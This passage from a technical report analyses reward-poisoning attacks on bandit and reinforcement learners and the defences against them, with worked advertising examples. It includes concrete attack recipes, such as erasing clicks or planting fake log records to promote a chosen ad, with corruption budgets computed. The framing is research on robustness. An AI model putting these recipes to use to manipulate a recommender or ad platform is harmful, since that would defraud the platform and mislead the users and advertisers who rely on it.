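The last row uses a damage of 492,750, 2 units of damage per unit of corruption, and the measured regret of 7,250 instead of a proved bound.

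When a before-choice attacker takes over a learner that randomises, nearly all of her corruption falls on rewards the learner never sees, because it has almost stopped pulling the arms she needs to suppress. An after-choice attacker corrupts only rewards the learner sees, so she has to corrupt a reward less often as her attack succeeds and the learner pulls those arms less.

### Predictable learners

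An attacker who acts before the learner chooses can predict a deterministic learner's next arm and corrupt only that arm's reward, so her total corruption is the same whether it is counted over all arms or only the pulled ones. Erasing about 265 clicks is therefore enough to promote ad 2 under UCB whether the attacker acts before or after the choice, and in neither case does UCB have a certified minimum corruption that grows linearly with the number of rounds.

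Against a before-choice attacker, ε-greedy is an intermediate case because it explores randomly but exploits predictably. The following calculation is this report's own. Let μ₁ be the mean reward of the best arm and μ₂ that of the second-best arm, which is the target. The attacker sets the best arm's reward to zero in each of the first T^γ rounds, whether or not the learner pulls it, and then stops.

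1. During the attack, the best arm's average is zero, so the learner soon settles on the target. It pulls the best arm about cγ log T times while exploring.
2. After the attack, the learner keeps exploring at the usual rate. By round T^s it has pulled the best arm about c(s − γ) log T more times and seen honest rewards.
3. The best arm's average is then about μ₁(s − γ)/s. This rises with s and reaches μ₁(1 − γ) at the end of the run.
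4. If μ₁(1 − γ) is below μ₂, the learner never returns to the best arm except to explore.

For long horizons, the attack therefore succeeds with total corruption of at most T^γ if γ exceeds 1 − μ₂/μ₁. For ad 2, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/0.6 = 1/6. To promote ad 3, the attacker has to zero the rewards of both other ads, and the threshold is 1 − 0.2/0.6 = 2/3. So ε-greedy has no linear certified cost for either target, despite its randomness.

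At realistic horizons, the attacker must stay well above the threshold, because the learner explores so rarely that luck matters. With c = 1 and a million rounds, it explores ad 1 only about 14 times. If γ = 1/2, the attacker erases about 600 clicks in the first 1,000 rounds, which contain roughly half of those pulls. Ad 1's average then ends near 0.3, well below ad 2's 0.5, although a run of lucky clicks could still put ad 1 ahead. Those 600 clicks are more than the 8 that an after-choice attacker needs against ε-greedy, but fewer than the 48,000 certified for Tsallis-INF against a before-choice attacker.

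ε-greedy is vulnerable because it does so much of its exploring early and gives every observation equal weight from then on. BARBAR avoids this by calculating new averages in each epoch, and Tsallis-INF by giving more weight to losses from arms it rarely pulls.

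## Defences against an attacker who sees the choice, and what they cost

BARBAR and the multi-layer race depend on the attacker not knowing which arm the learner will pull. To defend against an attacker who does know, Wang and colleagues use the fact that after N pulls of an arm, a total corruption of C can shift its average observed reward by at most C/N, no matter when the corruption occurs.

### Widened confidence intervals

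Their basic algorithm is successive elimination with the confidence intervals widened by C/N, an idea that Lykouris and colleagues had used against before-choice attackers. The learner has to know C or an upper bound on it. After each pass through the remaining arms, it discards any arm whose average is below the highest average by more than

2 · ( √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N ).

The regret bound follows in three steps.

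1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of each arm's true rewards stays within √(log(2KT/δ)/N) of its mean, and corruption moves the average by at most another C/N. The best arm's average therefore never falls far enough below another arm's for the learner to discard it.
2. Once each arm has 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C/Δ pulls, the sampling error and the corruption error are each at most Δ/8. The averages of the best arm and an arm with gap Δ are then at least Δ/2 apart. The threshold is at most Δ/2 by now, so the learner discards the worse arm.
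3. Each pull of that arm costs Δ, so the arm adds at most 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ + 8C to the regret.

With δ = K/T, summing over the suboptimal arms gives true regret of order

Σ log T/Δ + KC.

The attacker gains nothing by seeing the choice, because the C/N limit on the error she can cause holds however she times her changes. Lykouris and colleagues' analysis of the same algorithm allowed each arm on the order of (log T + C)/Δ² pulls, so corruption could add regret on the order of C/Δ per arm. For an arm with a gap of Δ = 0.1, that is ten times as much as in the newer analysis. The newer bound is smaller because it treats sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√N, separately from the error caused by a fixed amount of corruption, which shrinks like 1/N.

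### Hiding the best arm

The factor K is unavoidable against this attacker. Wang and colleagues prove this with an argument from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. One arm always gives a reward of ε and the others always give zero. Whenever the learner pulls the rewarding arm, the attacker changes the reward to zero. Each change uses ε of her budget C, so she can make this arm look like the others for C/ε pulls.

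Until the attacker's budget runs out, the learner sees only zeros and cannot tell the arms apart. After (K/2) · (C/ε) rounds, at least half the arms have been pulled at most C/ε times each. If the arm with the nonzero reward is one of them, the learner has missed a reward of ε in all but at most C/ε rounds, and has lost at least (K/2 − 1)C. With ten arms, the learner therefore loses at least 4 units of reward per unit of corruption.

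An attacker who had to act before the choice would need to change the best arm's reward in every round. Her budget would last only C/ε rounds, and this attack would add at most C to the learner's regret. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025), the conference version of the BARBAT paper, gives a lower bound of order C for this kind of attacker, without the factor K.

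### What it costs to assume a budget

In practice, the platform doesn't know how much an attacker will spend, so it has to choose an assumed budget B and use it in place of C. The certified cost of causing any damage above the bound is then B.

Suppose a platform has ten ads, one with a click rate of 0.6 and nine with 0.5, and runs for a million rounds. Always showing one of the worse ads would lose 100,000 clicks. The clean term Σ log T/Δ is about 1,240. Ignoring constants, the assumed budget has the following effect.

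| Assumed budget B | Most clicks lost if the attacker spends at most B | Certified cost of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,240 | none |
| 100 | 2,240 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 11,240 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 101,240 | none, because no larger loss is possible |

The platform loses clicks to this protection even if nobody attacks it. Wider intervals take longer to separate, and the learner cannot discard an ad with gap Δ until 2B/N is below about Δ, which takes at least 2B/Δ showings. Those showings lose 2B clicks per ad, or 18B for the nine worse ads. With B = 5,000, each ad needs at least 100,000 showings, so the learner shows all ten in turn for the entire million rounds. It then loses 90,000 clicks, as many as if it chose ads at random.

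The guarantee doesn't cover corruption above B. The learner's threshold allows for corruption of B on each of the two arms it compares, but the attacker must divide her corruption between them, so the learner keeps the best ad at least until the total exceeds 2B. Soon after that, the protection fails completely. With B = 1,000 and δ = K/T, an attacker who erases every click on the best ad needs to erase about 3,400 before the learner discards it. The learner never shows the ad again, and the platform loses about 0.1 clicks in every later round, or nearly 100,000 in total.

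### Whether protection could be cheaper

The platform above incurs on the order of K clicks of clean regret for each unit of corruption it is protected against. A version of the ceiling argument shows that no learner can do much better.

Suppose that, without corruption, arm 1 is the best and each of the other K − 1 arms is worse by Δ. If the learner's clean regret is R, at least one of those arms gets no more than R/((K − 1)Δ) pulls on average. Suppose instead that this arm is better than arm 1 by Δ, but an attacker lowers its reward by 2Δ on average whenever the learner pulls it. The learner sees the same rewards as in the first problem, so it keeps pulling arm 1 and has regret of about ΔT. The attacker changes rewards by a total of at most 2R/(K − 1) on average. To be safe from an attacker with budget B, a learner therefore needs clean regret of at least about (K − 1)B/2.

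This ceiling is lower than the 2R an attacker needs to promote a target of her choice, because here she has to hide only one arm, and with many arms there is always one that the learner seldom tries. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* cites a result of the same form by He and colleagues. Corruption of order R/d can force linear regret on learners that predict rewards from d features of each arm and do not know the budget.

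A learner can choose at random and still be robust to an after-choice attacker if it limits how much any one observation counts. Wang and colleagues regard randomised choice as ineffective against this attacker, since she can wait for a rare arm to come up. Di and Gu give a robust randomised learner for arms described by d features, when an adversary may also choose the true rewards afresh each round. The learner gives each arm a radius that never shrinks, and it uses these radii, instead of the inverse of the arm's probability, to control how strongly an observation can move its estimates. With a known budget C, its regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of order dC matches the corruption term. Di and Gu also report an earlier bound by Yang and colleagues (2020) for K unrelated arms, √(KT log K) + KC log T. Both learners must be given C, so the certified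 cost is again a single threshold.

### Learners that do not know the budget

When the attacker's budget, C, is unknown, the simplest response is to assume a budget of B = √(T/K). This is the largest B for which the regret added by protection, KB, stays within the √(KT) that a learner may lose anyway when gaps are small. Regret is then of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, if C is below √(T/K), but may be linear in T if C is above it. For ten arms and a million rounds, √(T/K) is about 316 and √(KT) is about 3,162.

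Wang and colleagues also give a phased algorithm that changes the assumed budget during the run. The first phase lasts K rounds, and each later phase is twice as long as the one before. In each phase, the learner pulls the remaining arms equally often, calculates averages from that phase alone, and discards arms by the same kind of rule as before. The assumed budget stays at √(T/K) in the early phases and later halves with each phase. With ten arms and a million rounds, it is 316 for the first ten phases, then 256, 128, 64 and so on.

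The learner can assume less corruption as phases get longer. A given amount of corruption moves the averages less in a long phase, so the learner can tolerate being wrong about the budget. Here is a rough version of the argument for C below √(T/K).

1. As long as the assumed budget is at least C, the learner keeps the best arm.
2. Let L be the length of the first phase in which the assumed budget is below C. The learner pulls each remaining arm at least L/K times in this phase. If the attacker gets the best arm discarded, an arm within about 2KC/L of it must remain.
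3. The assumed budget has about log₂ C halvings left by then, so at most about log₂ C further phases follow. Each is twice as long as the last, and together they last at most on the order of C · L rounds.
4. The loss from discarding the best arm is therefore at most of order C · L · KC/L, which is KC². Later mistakes of the same kind add smaller amounts.

Total regret is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. By the ceiling theorem, a learner with clean regret of order √T cannot achieve a smaller exponent on C.

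Inverting the bound gives a certified minimum corruption of √((D − √(KT))/K) for damage D. Linear damage therefore requires corruption of order √(T/K), which Wang and colleagues note is the same order as with a fixed assumed budget of √(T/K). For smaller damage, the phased algorithm's guarantee is weaker. To make the ten-ad platform lose 100,000 clicks, an attacker needs at least 98 false clicks under the phased algorithm's bound and 316 under the fixed-budget bound, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues recommend the phased algorithm because it should do better in practice when there is little corruption. In their simulation without an attack, it had lower regret than the fixed version.

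### Running several assumed budgets at once

Another way to handle an unknown budget is to run about log₂ T copies of a known-budget learner, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A selection algorithm chooses which copy to follow in each round, based on the reward each has earned. The ideal copy is the one with the smallest assumed budget that is at least C, because the attacker may mislead a copy with a smaller budget, and a copy with a larger one explores more than necessary.

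For the copies, Wang and colleagues use a version of successive elimination that stops discarding arms once each remaining arm has T/K pulls, and from then on pulls the remaining arms equally. To see what this achieves, choose some gap ε. The learner discards an arm with a gap above ε after at most about (log T + C)/ε² pulls, so these arms cost about K(log T + C)/ε in total. Arms with smaller gaps cost at most εT. The two amounts are equal when ε = √(K(log T + C)/T), and the regret is then of order

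√(KT(log T + C)).

For a known budget, this bound is worse than √(KT) + KC. But it grows only as √C, which helps because the selection algorithms magnify the dependence on C. Up to logarithmic factors, the combined regret is of order KC√T with the selection algorithm CORRAL and √(KC) · T^(2/3) with EXP3.P, a variant of Exp3. Starting from the additive bound would have given KC²√T and C√K · T^(2/3), respectively. Both of Wang and colleagues' bounds have the smallest exponent on C that the ceiling theorem allows.

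The table inverts all four bounds for ten arms and a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

| Damage | Fixed budget of 316 | Phased | Copies with CORRAL | Copies with EXP3.P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 316 | 26 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 50,000 | 316 | 68 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 98 | 10 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 316 | 223 | 50 | 250 |

For damage close to T, EXP3.P's certified cost rises to T^(2/3)/K, or 1,000 here, well above the others, because the learner accepts more clean regret. But a single learner with a fixed budget of 1,000 has clean regret of order 10,000, less than the 31,600 that the EXP3.P bound allows even for C = 1, and its certified cost is 1,000 for any loss above 10,000. By worst-case bounds, the platform does at least as well if it picks one budget and accepts the clean regret that comes with it. An adaptive algorithm is worth using if its usual losses are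 much lower than its bound.

The selection step may also be vulnerable to this attacker. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm* notes that COBE, another method of combining learners, requires the attacker to fix her corruption before the selector draws a copy. An after-choice attacker can often work out which copy is in control and use her budget only when that copy is a robust one. Wang and colleagues obtain their bounds by inserting the copies' regret into a general model-selection theorem, and they do not separately analyse an attack on the selection itself.

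### What the simulations add

Wang and colleagues compared these learners on ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds. The attacker used Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB until she had spent a budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000. The multi-layer race did well without an attack, did poorly at a budget of 6,000 and failed at 9,000. Among the learners that did not know the budget, only the versions with several copies kept their regret sublinear at 9,000.

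These budgets are far larger than the unknown-budget guarantees cover. With these values of K and T, √(T/K) is 141 and T^(2/3)/K is 342. The simulations therefore test how the learners respond to one attack, which was designed for a different algorithm. An attacker who knew the learners' rules might do much better.

The results for known budgets are also hard to interpret. Under the published rule, a learner set for a budget of 9,000 needs more than 20,000 pulls of each arm before it can discard even the worst one, and with ten arms that takes up the whole run. Unless the simulations used narrower intervals, this learner pulled every arm equally often throughout. It would have lost about 45,000, half the loss from always pulling the worst arm.

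### Giving up on sublinear regret

Zuo aims for a competitive ratio instead of regret that grows more slowly than T. A learner has competitive ratio 1 − ε if it collects at least that share of the best arm's expected total reward, apart from an amount that grows more slowly than T. Zuo's learners achieve this for any chosen ε with probability at least 1 − 1/T if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker's total corruption is a vanishing fraction of T, and T is large enough. No learner can achieve a ratio of 1 against every such attacker. A learner with linear clean regret falls short even without an attack, and by the ceiling theorem, a sublinear attack can make any other learner fall short.

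Zuo's simpler algorithm, the smoothed myopic response, pulls the arm with the highest observed average reward with probability 1 − (K − 1)ρ and each other arm with probability ρ. It is ε-greedy with a constant exploration rate. Because the algorithm never stops exploring any arm, the attacker has to keep corrupting rewards to hide the best one.

Zuo's proof bounds how long corruption can mislead the learner. After t rounds, the learner has very probably pulled every arm at least ρt/2 times. Once t exceeds 16C/(ρΔ), that is at least 8C/Δ pulls per arm, so corruption can move an arm's average by at most Δ/8. If t is also large enough to average out the noise, the learner ranks the best arm above any arm with gap Δ from then on. An attacker who wants to keep such an arm ranked first until the end therefore needs corruption of at least ρΔT/16. This proven lower bound grows linearly in T, and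 it holds against an attacker who sees every choice and whose budget the learner does not know.

This protection makes the learner's clean regret linear too. On the ten-ad platform with ρ = 0.01, exploration loses 9,000 clicks in a million rounds. Ignoring constants, the attacker needs about ρΔT = 1,000 false clicks to take over. Widened intervals with B = 1,000 offer a similar tradeoff, losing about 11,240 clicks. In both cases, the platform loses on the order of K clicks for each unit of protection. Unlike successive elimination, Zuo's learner can recover from an attack.

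The competitive ratio alone is a loose guarantee. With ε = 0.1 and a best click rate of 0.6, it allows a loss of 60,000 clicks in a million rounds. A learner could show an ad with a click rate of 0.55 in every round and stay within that limit, although Zuo's learner would resist an attack promoting that ad.

In Zuo's simulations, two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and a run lasts 100,000 rounds. The attacker erases every reward from the better arm until she has used up a budget of 1,000, which takes about 2,000 pulls of that arm. Unaltered rewards then raise the arm's average, which passes 0.2 after about 3,333 pulls in total. The number of rounds this takes depends on ρ, and the expected losses are as follows.

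| Exploration probability ρ | Rounds until the better arm leads | Reward lost under attack | Reward lost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | more than 100,000 | 29,400 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 66,700 | 19,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 33,300 | 11,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 16,700 | 9,000 | 6,000 |

Zuo's plots show the same pattern: more exploration finds the better arm sooner but loses more in the long run.

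The other algorithm, the quantal response, explores more selectively. It divides each arm's average by the highest average and pulls the arm with probability proportional to e^(λ · ratio), so arms that look nearly as good as the leader get most of the exploration. This wastes fewer pulls on bad arms, but the learner also almost never pulls an arm that the attacker has made look worthless. The proof sets λ = 2K/ε, which is 200 for ten arms and ε = 0.1. If the attacker has driven an arm's average to zero, the learner pulls it with a probability of about e^(−200) per round, so uncorrupted rewards cannot restore the average within any practical horizon. Zuo's listing of the algorithm uses a smaller λ, which explores more, but the proof does not cover that value.

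## When linked rewards or limited access make cheap attacks impossible

The general attack on a learner lowers the rewards of every arm except the target. This works when the arms are independent, because false rewards from one arm do not affect the learner's estimates for the others. In a linear bandit, each arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of its known features. The weights are unknown but the same for all arms, so a false reward from one arm can change the learner's estimates for the others.

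Suppose three ads for one product offer discounts of 10%, 20% and 30% and have click rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The learner assumes that the click rate is a linear function of the discount. An attacker wants to promote the 20% ad, but on any straight line the middle ad's click rate is the average of the other two, so it cannot be higher than both. Falsifying the 20% ad's own rewards therefore does not help. If she erases clicks on the 30% ad, the fitted line tilts and the 10% ad looks better. If she erases clicks on both the 10% and 30% ads, the line falls below the click rate of 0.5 that the learner keeps observing on the 20% ad. A successful attack would have the learner show that ad in almost every round, so its genuine rewards would soon outweigh the false ones.

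However, she can promote the 10% ad with little corruption, even though it is the worst of the three. She leaves its click rate at 0.4 and erases clicks on the others until their rates appear to be 0.3 and 0.2. These three rates lie on a straight line, so the false rewards are consistent with the genuine ones.

### The condition for a cheap takeover

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, study after-choice attackers in this setting. They call a problem attackable for a given target if, against every learner with sublinear clean regret, some attack achieves a takeover with corruption that grows more slowly than T. Let x be the target's feature vector, x_a another arm's, and θ the true weights. The attacker looks for false weights θ′ that make ε as large as possible, subject to

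- x·θ′ ≥ ε + x_a·θ′ for every other arm a,
- x·θ′ = x·θ,
- ‖θ′‖ ≤ 1.

Under the false weights, the target arm must keep its true mean reward, and that reward must exceed every other arm's by at least ε. The limit on the length of θ′ keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. Wang, Xu and Wang prove that the problem is attackable exactly when the largest possible ε is positive.

Their example has three arms with two features each. The table gives the arms' mean rewards under the true weights and two sets of false ones. (Dividing all the vectors by ten satisfies the length limit and changes nothing else.)

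| Arm's features | True weights (1, 1) | False weights (−2, 1) | False weights (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

When the only arms are (0, 1) and (1, 2), an attacker can promote (0, 1) by generating false rewards from the weights (−2, 1). Adding the arm (−1, 2) prevents this. The features of (1, 2) and (−1, 2) add up to four times those of (0, 1), so under any weights their rewards add up to four times its reward. The attacker has to leave that reward at 1, so the other two rewards add up to 4 and at least one of them must be 2 or more, which is higher than the reward of (0, 1). She can still promote (−1, 2), which has the same true reward as (0, 1), by using the weights (−1, 0).

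If the length limit does not matter, a target with a positive mean reward is protected exactly when some weighted average of the other arms' feature vectors equals the target's vector multiplied by 1 or more. In the table, the average of the other two arms' vectors is twice the target's vector, and for the 20% ad, the average equals the target's vector. This protection therefore requires more arms than independent features, and it never occurs for positive rewards if all feature vectors have the same length.

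Arms are independent when each has its own feature. Wang, Xu and Wang conclude that such problems are always attackable, but their proof puts no limit on how far the attacker can lower the other arms. The length limit creates exceptions when the target is very bad. With two independent arms and a target whose mean is −0.9, the attacker can lower the other arm's apparent mean only to about −0.44, so the target still looks worse.

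### Why an ordinary learner can resist

If the largest ε is positive, the attacker replaces each non-target reward with one generated from the false weights, and her total corruption is at most of the order of the learner's clean regret divided by ε. If the largest ε is zero or negative, Wang, Xu and Wang show that LinUCB, a standard algorithm with no special defences, resists every attack with sublinear corruption. LinUCB estimates the weights by regression on all past rewards, then pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus, which is larger for arms whose features point in directions the learner has rarely observed.

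1. Suppose sublinear corruption makes LinUCB pull the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The target's genuine rewards outweigh the corruption, so the estimate of its mean approaches the truth.
2. The target's bonus shrinks like √(log T/T). The other arms get far fewer pulls, so their bonuses shrink more slowly and end up larger.
3. LinUCB still prefers the target, so its estimated reward must be strictly higher than every other arm's.
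4. LinUCB's estimated weights then satisfy the attacker's three conditions with a positive ε, which is impossible.

In the three-arm example, the indices of (1, 2) and (−1, 2) add up to at least four times that of the target, (0, 1), because LinUCB's bonuses obey the triangle inequality. LinUCB can therefore choose the target only when the target's index is zero or negative. The attacker has to lower the target's estimated mean from 1 to below 0 and keep it there, which takes corruption of about T.

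This protects a particular arm from promotion, but it doesn't necessarily protect the learner's total reward. In the example, the attacker can promote (−1, 2) with little corruption, and doing so reduces the learner's reward as much as promoting (0, 1) would. Among the discount ads, the one the attacker can promote does the most damage. So neither problem has a linear certified cost for true regret under LinUCB.

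The protection also depends on the learner using the linear model. UCB would treat the three discount ads as unrelated, so an attacker could promote any of them with logarithmic corruption. But if the linear model is wrong, it causes losses even without an attack. If the 20% ad is actually the most popular, LinUCB would still never rank it above both of the others.

An attacker who does not know the true weights must estimate the target's mean before choosing false weights. Wang, Xu and Wang describe a two-stage attack for this case. For the first √T rounds, the attacker falsifies all rewards so that the target looks best, and records the target's true rewards as the learner pulls it. She then solves the optimisation problem using the estimated mean. If the bandit looks attackable, she falsifies only the other arms' rewards from then on, except for one large correction to the target's.

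The attack on LinUCB uses total corruption of order T^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors, or about 32,000 over a million rounds if constants and those factors are ignored. A similar attack on Robust Phased Elimination, a robust learner, uses order T^(4/5), or about 63,000. Both attacks also succeeded in simulations with 30 arms and ten features. But the simulations tested only attackable problems, because all the feature vectors had length 1, which made every target with a positive mean attackable.

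### Decisions made in sequence

In a Markov decision process, an agent's actions affect its next state as well as its immediate reward. At each of the H steps in an episode, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a random new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. A policy specifies an action for each state. In a linear Markov decision process, the mean rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action.

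Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extend the attackability condition to this setting. The attacker now wants the learner to follow a target policy. Let Q′(s, a) be the expected total reward, under false rewards, from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. The attacker chooses false reward weights for each step to make ε as large as possible, subject to

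- Q′(s, target action) ≥ ε + Q′(s, a) for every other action a,
- the target action's false mean reward in s equals its true mean reward,
- the false weights at each step have length at most √d, where d is the number of features.

The first two conditions apply at every step and in every state that the target policy can reach. With H = 1, they reduce to the condition for linear bandits.

If the optimum is positive, the attacker can use sublinear corruption to make any learner with sublinear regret follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, changing rewards only when the learner departs from that policy. If the optimum is negative, some standard learner resists every attack with sublinear corruption. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also classify problems with an optimum of zero as robust, but their main proof doesn't cover that case, and their separate argument for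 it considers only attacks that use false weights of the kind in the program.

Sequential decisions can protect a learner even when no two actions share features. Suppose a website shows each visitor a landing page and then a product page. Everyone who reaches product page A buys, and nobody buys on product page B. Landing page 1 always leads to A, while landing page 2 leads to A for 10% of visitors. If each purchase gives a reward of 1, landing page 1 earns an average of 1 per visitor and landing page 2 earns 0.1.

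An attacker promoting landing page 2 cannot succeed by erasing the purchases that follow landing page 1 unless she falsifies rewards in a fixed share of all episodes. The learner pools all the rewards from product page A, and landing page 2 keeps sending a tenth of all visitors there, so their genuine purchases would outweigh a few erased ones. The only way to avoid falsifying so many rewards is to report a penalty of more than 0.9 on landing page 1 itself. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that their proof still works if a limit on each change replaces the limit on the weights. If that limit is 0.5, landing page 1 still appears to earn 0.5, so the optimum is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the attacker cannot succeed without falsifying rewards in a fixed share of episodes.

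The learner in the negative case is LSVI-UCB, which extends LinUCB to problems with several steps. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step, using regression to estimate the total future reward of each action and adding a bonus for uncertainty. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, including the bonus, in each state.

The proof is by contradiction. If an attack with sublinear corruption succeeds, the learner visits every state and action on the target policy's path a number of times proportional to T, so the corruption there averages out. The estimates for the last step are then accurate, and since each step's estimates are computed from those of the next step, the earlier ones are accurate too. Actions off the path have larger bonuses unless their features are combinations of those on it. Since LSVI-UCB still chooses the target actions, the alternatives cannot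 have higher estimated values. In the limit, the learner's estimates satisfy the program's conditions with an ε of at least zero, which contradicts a negative optimum.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged running robot. These tasks are not linear, so a neural network first learned an approximately linear representation of each. Where the program predicted a successful attack, the learner adopted the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. Where it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. The same task could be attackable in one training run and robust in another, because the learned features differed. The prediction therefore applies to a particular representation, and an operator could not assume that it would hold for the same task under another.

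### What robust linear learners guarantee

Attackability depends on the particular problem and target, while a regret bound must hold for all problems. Plain LinUCB has no useful bound of this kind under corruption. Wang, Xu and Wang remark that LinUCB has sublinear regret whenever corruption is of lower order than √T. This cannot be true in general, because with independent arms LinUCB is a version of UCB, which an attacker can control with logarithmic corruption.

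A false reward does the most harm when the pulled arm's features point in a direction the learner knows little about. He and colleagues therefore give such observations less weight. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, works like LinUCB but weights each observation by the smaller of 1 and α/u, where u measures the learner's uncertainty about the pulled arm. One unit of corruption can then shift the estimate by at most α, relative to the learner's uncertainty. With α of about √d/B, an attacker with budget B widens the confidence bounds by only a constant factor. Lower weights slow down learning in unfamiliar directions, which adds regret of order dB. For a known budget, the true regret is of order

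d√T + dB,

up to logarithmic factors. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* introduced Robust Phased Elimination, which combines widened confidence intervals with pulls spread over a small set of arms that covers every feature direction. Its corruption term is larger, at d^(3/2)B, but the paper proves that no learner can do better than order dB.

For independent arms, the corruption term was KB. If a platform has 1,000 ads described by five features and assumes a corruption budget of 1,000, KB is a million clicks. That is the most the learner could lose over a million rounds, so the guarantee is worthless. CW-OFUL's bound is about 10,000 clicks, leaving out constants and logarithms. Under this bound, an attacker would have to exceed the assumed budget of 1,000 to cause a larger loss.

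When the budget is unknown, the attacker's timing matters as much as it does for independent arms. The table shows the certified lower bound on the corruption needed to make this platform lose 100,000 clicks in a million rounds, again omitting constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Attacker | True regret is at most of order | Certified cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Phased Elimination | after-choice | √(dT) + d^(3/2)C + d²C² | 62 |
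| CW-OFUL with an assumed budget of √T | after-choice | d√T, if C is at most √T | 1,000 |
| CW-OFUL combined with COBE | before-choice | d√T + dC | 19,000 |

In the last row, COBE chooses among copies of CW-OFUL with different assumed budgets. He et al. note that this gives the same bound as knowing the budget, provided that C is all-arm corruption and the attacker acts first. The bound then guarantees that a takeover requires corruption of order ΔT/d. Against an after-choice attacker, no learner with clean regret of order d√T can improve on the 1,000 by more than constant and logarithmic factors, because corruption of order √T is enough to cause linear regret on some problem.

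CW-OFUL's bound for a known budget measures corruption on the pulled arm, so the argument in Liu and colleagues' *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* shows that it covers both the attacker who acts before the learner chooses an arm and the one who acts after. COBE's bound covers only the attacker who acts before the choice.

An after-choice attacker can still face a linear certified cost if the features vary enough. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* considers arms whose features change randomly in every round, for instance because each visitor is different. A greedy learner, which always pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward, has regret of order (√(dT) + C)/λ without knowing C, where λ measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. Nearly every pull provides information about all the weights, so the attacker cannot wait for rare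 exploratory pulls and has to corrupt rewards throughout the run to keep the estimates wrong. With λ = 0.1, the certified cost of making the learner lose 100,000 clicks is about 7,800.

### Poisoning only the starting log

Many platforms start a bandit learner on a log of past interactions. *Beyond Reward Suppression* studies an attacker who has access only to this log and plants fake records in it. She sees the genuine records and knows the learner's algorithm and the horizon. Each fake record must have a valid reward, such as a click or no click. She succeeds if, with high probability, UCB chooses the target arm in every round after deployment.

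*Beyond Reward Suppression* uses Jun and colleagues' version of UCB, with a bonus of 3σ√(log t/N). For rewards between 0 and 1, the attack uses two kinds of fake records to keep the target arm's average above a chosen level ρ and every other arm's index too low to overtake the target.

- Each other arm gets records with a reward of 0 until its bonus is below about ρ, which takes roughly 9σ² log T/ρ² records.
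- The target gets records with a reward of 1. If its true mean is above ρ, one is enough. If its true mean is zero, genuine rewards keep pulling its average down, and she needs about ρT records for the average to stay above ρ until the end.

For a target whose mean is zero, the total is therefore about

ρT + 9σ²(K − 1) log T/ρ².

A higher ρ means more records for the target and fewer for the other arms. The total is smallest when ρ = (18σ²(K − 1) log T/T)^(1/3). At this value, the total grows as T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) and the target accounts for two-thirds of it, as mentioned earlier. The table evaluates the formula at σ = 0.5 for three ads, one of which nobody ever clicks.

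| Horizon T | Fake records needed to promote the unclicked ad | Share of T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 75,000 | 7.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 8,600,000 | 0.9% |

An attacker needs far fewer records to promote a target with a higher mean μ. When μ is known, the number is of order K log T/μ², as long as μ is above about (K log T/T)^(1/3). To promote ad 2, which has a click rate of 0.5, the attacker needs about 124 records without clicks for each of the other two ads. These roughly 250 records make the platform lose 100,000 clicks over a million rounds.

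However, the attacker has to be sure that the target's mean is high enough. The attack in the paper uses a cautious estimate of this mean from the genuine log. For ad 2, the estimate stays at zero until the log contains about 120 genuine showings, assuming that half of them led to clicks and δ is 0.05. With fewer showings, the attack uses as many records as it would for an ad that nobody clicks. An attacker who knows ad 2's click rate from elsewhere doesn't need the extra records.

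The paper tested the attack on film ratings, targeting a film that only 1.6% of raters liked. In every run, UCB chose that film in every round after deployment. An attacker who could set the other films' rewards to zero throughout the run, but did not promote the target, did worse. With ten films and a million rounds, UCB still chose other films in nearly half of the rounds. A small number of favourable records was therefore more effective than the ability to intervene throughout the run, at least for a target this unpopular.

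The paper shows that an attacker who loses access after deployment can still succeed with a sublinear number of records against any learner that seldom pulls arms whose averages stay below the leader's. In the paper's attack, the number of records grows at the same rate for Thompson sampling as for UCB, and is at most of order √(KT log T) for ε-greedy. With three ads and a million rounds, the attack on ε-greedy uses about 14,000 records, even if nobody ever clicks on the target ad.

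A learner can defeat this attacker by ignoring the log. It then has to learn everything from its own rounds, but for the original three ads it would lose only about 170 clicks in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The paper's cost formulas assume only a few genuine records per arm, and a log that small is worth little compared with the 100,000 clicks the learner could lose if the log is poisoned. Larger logs are more valuable. Their genuine records make the averages harder to shift, but they also reduce the bonuses that the attacker would otherwise have to overcome. The paper leaves open how these two effects balance, and whether filtering or discounting old records could keep most of a log's value.

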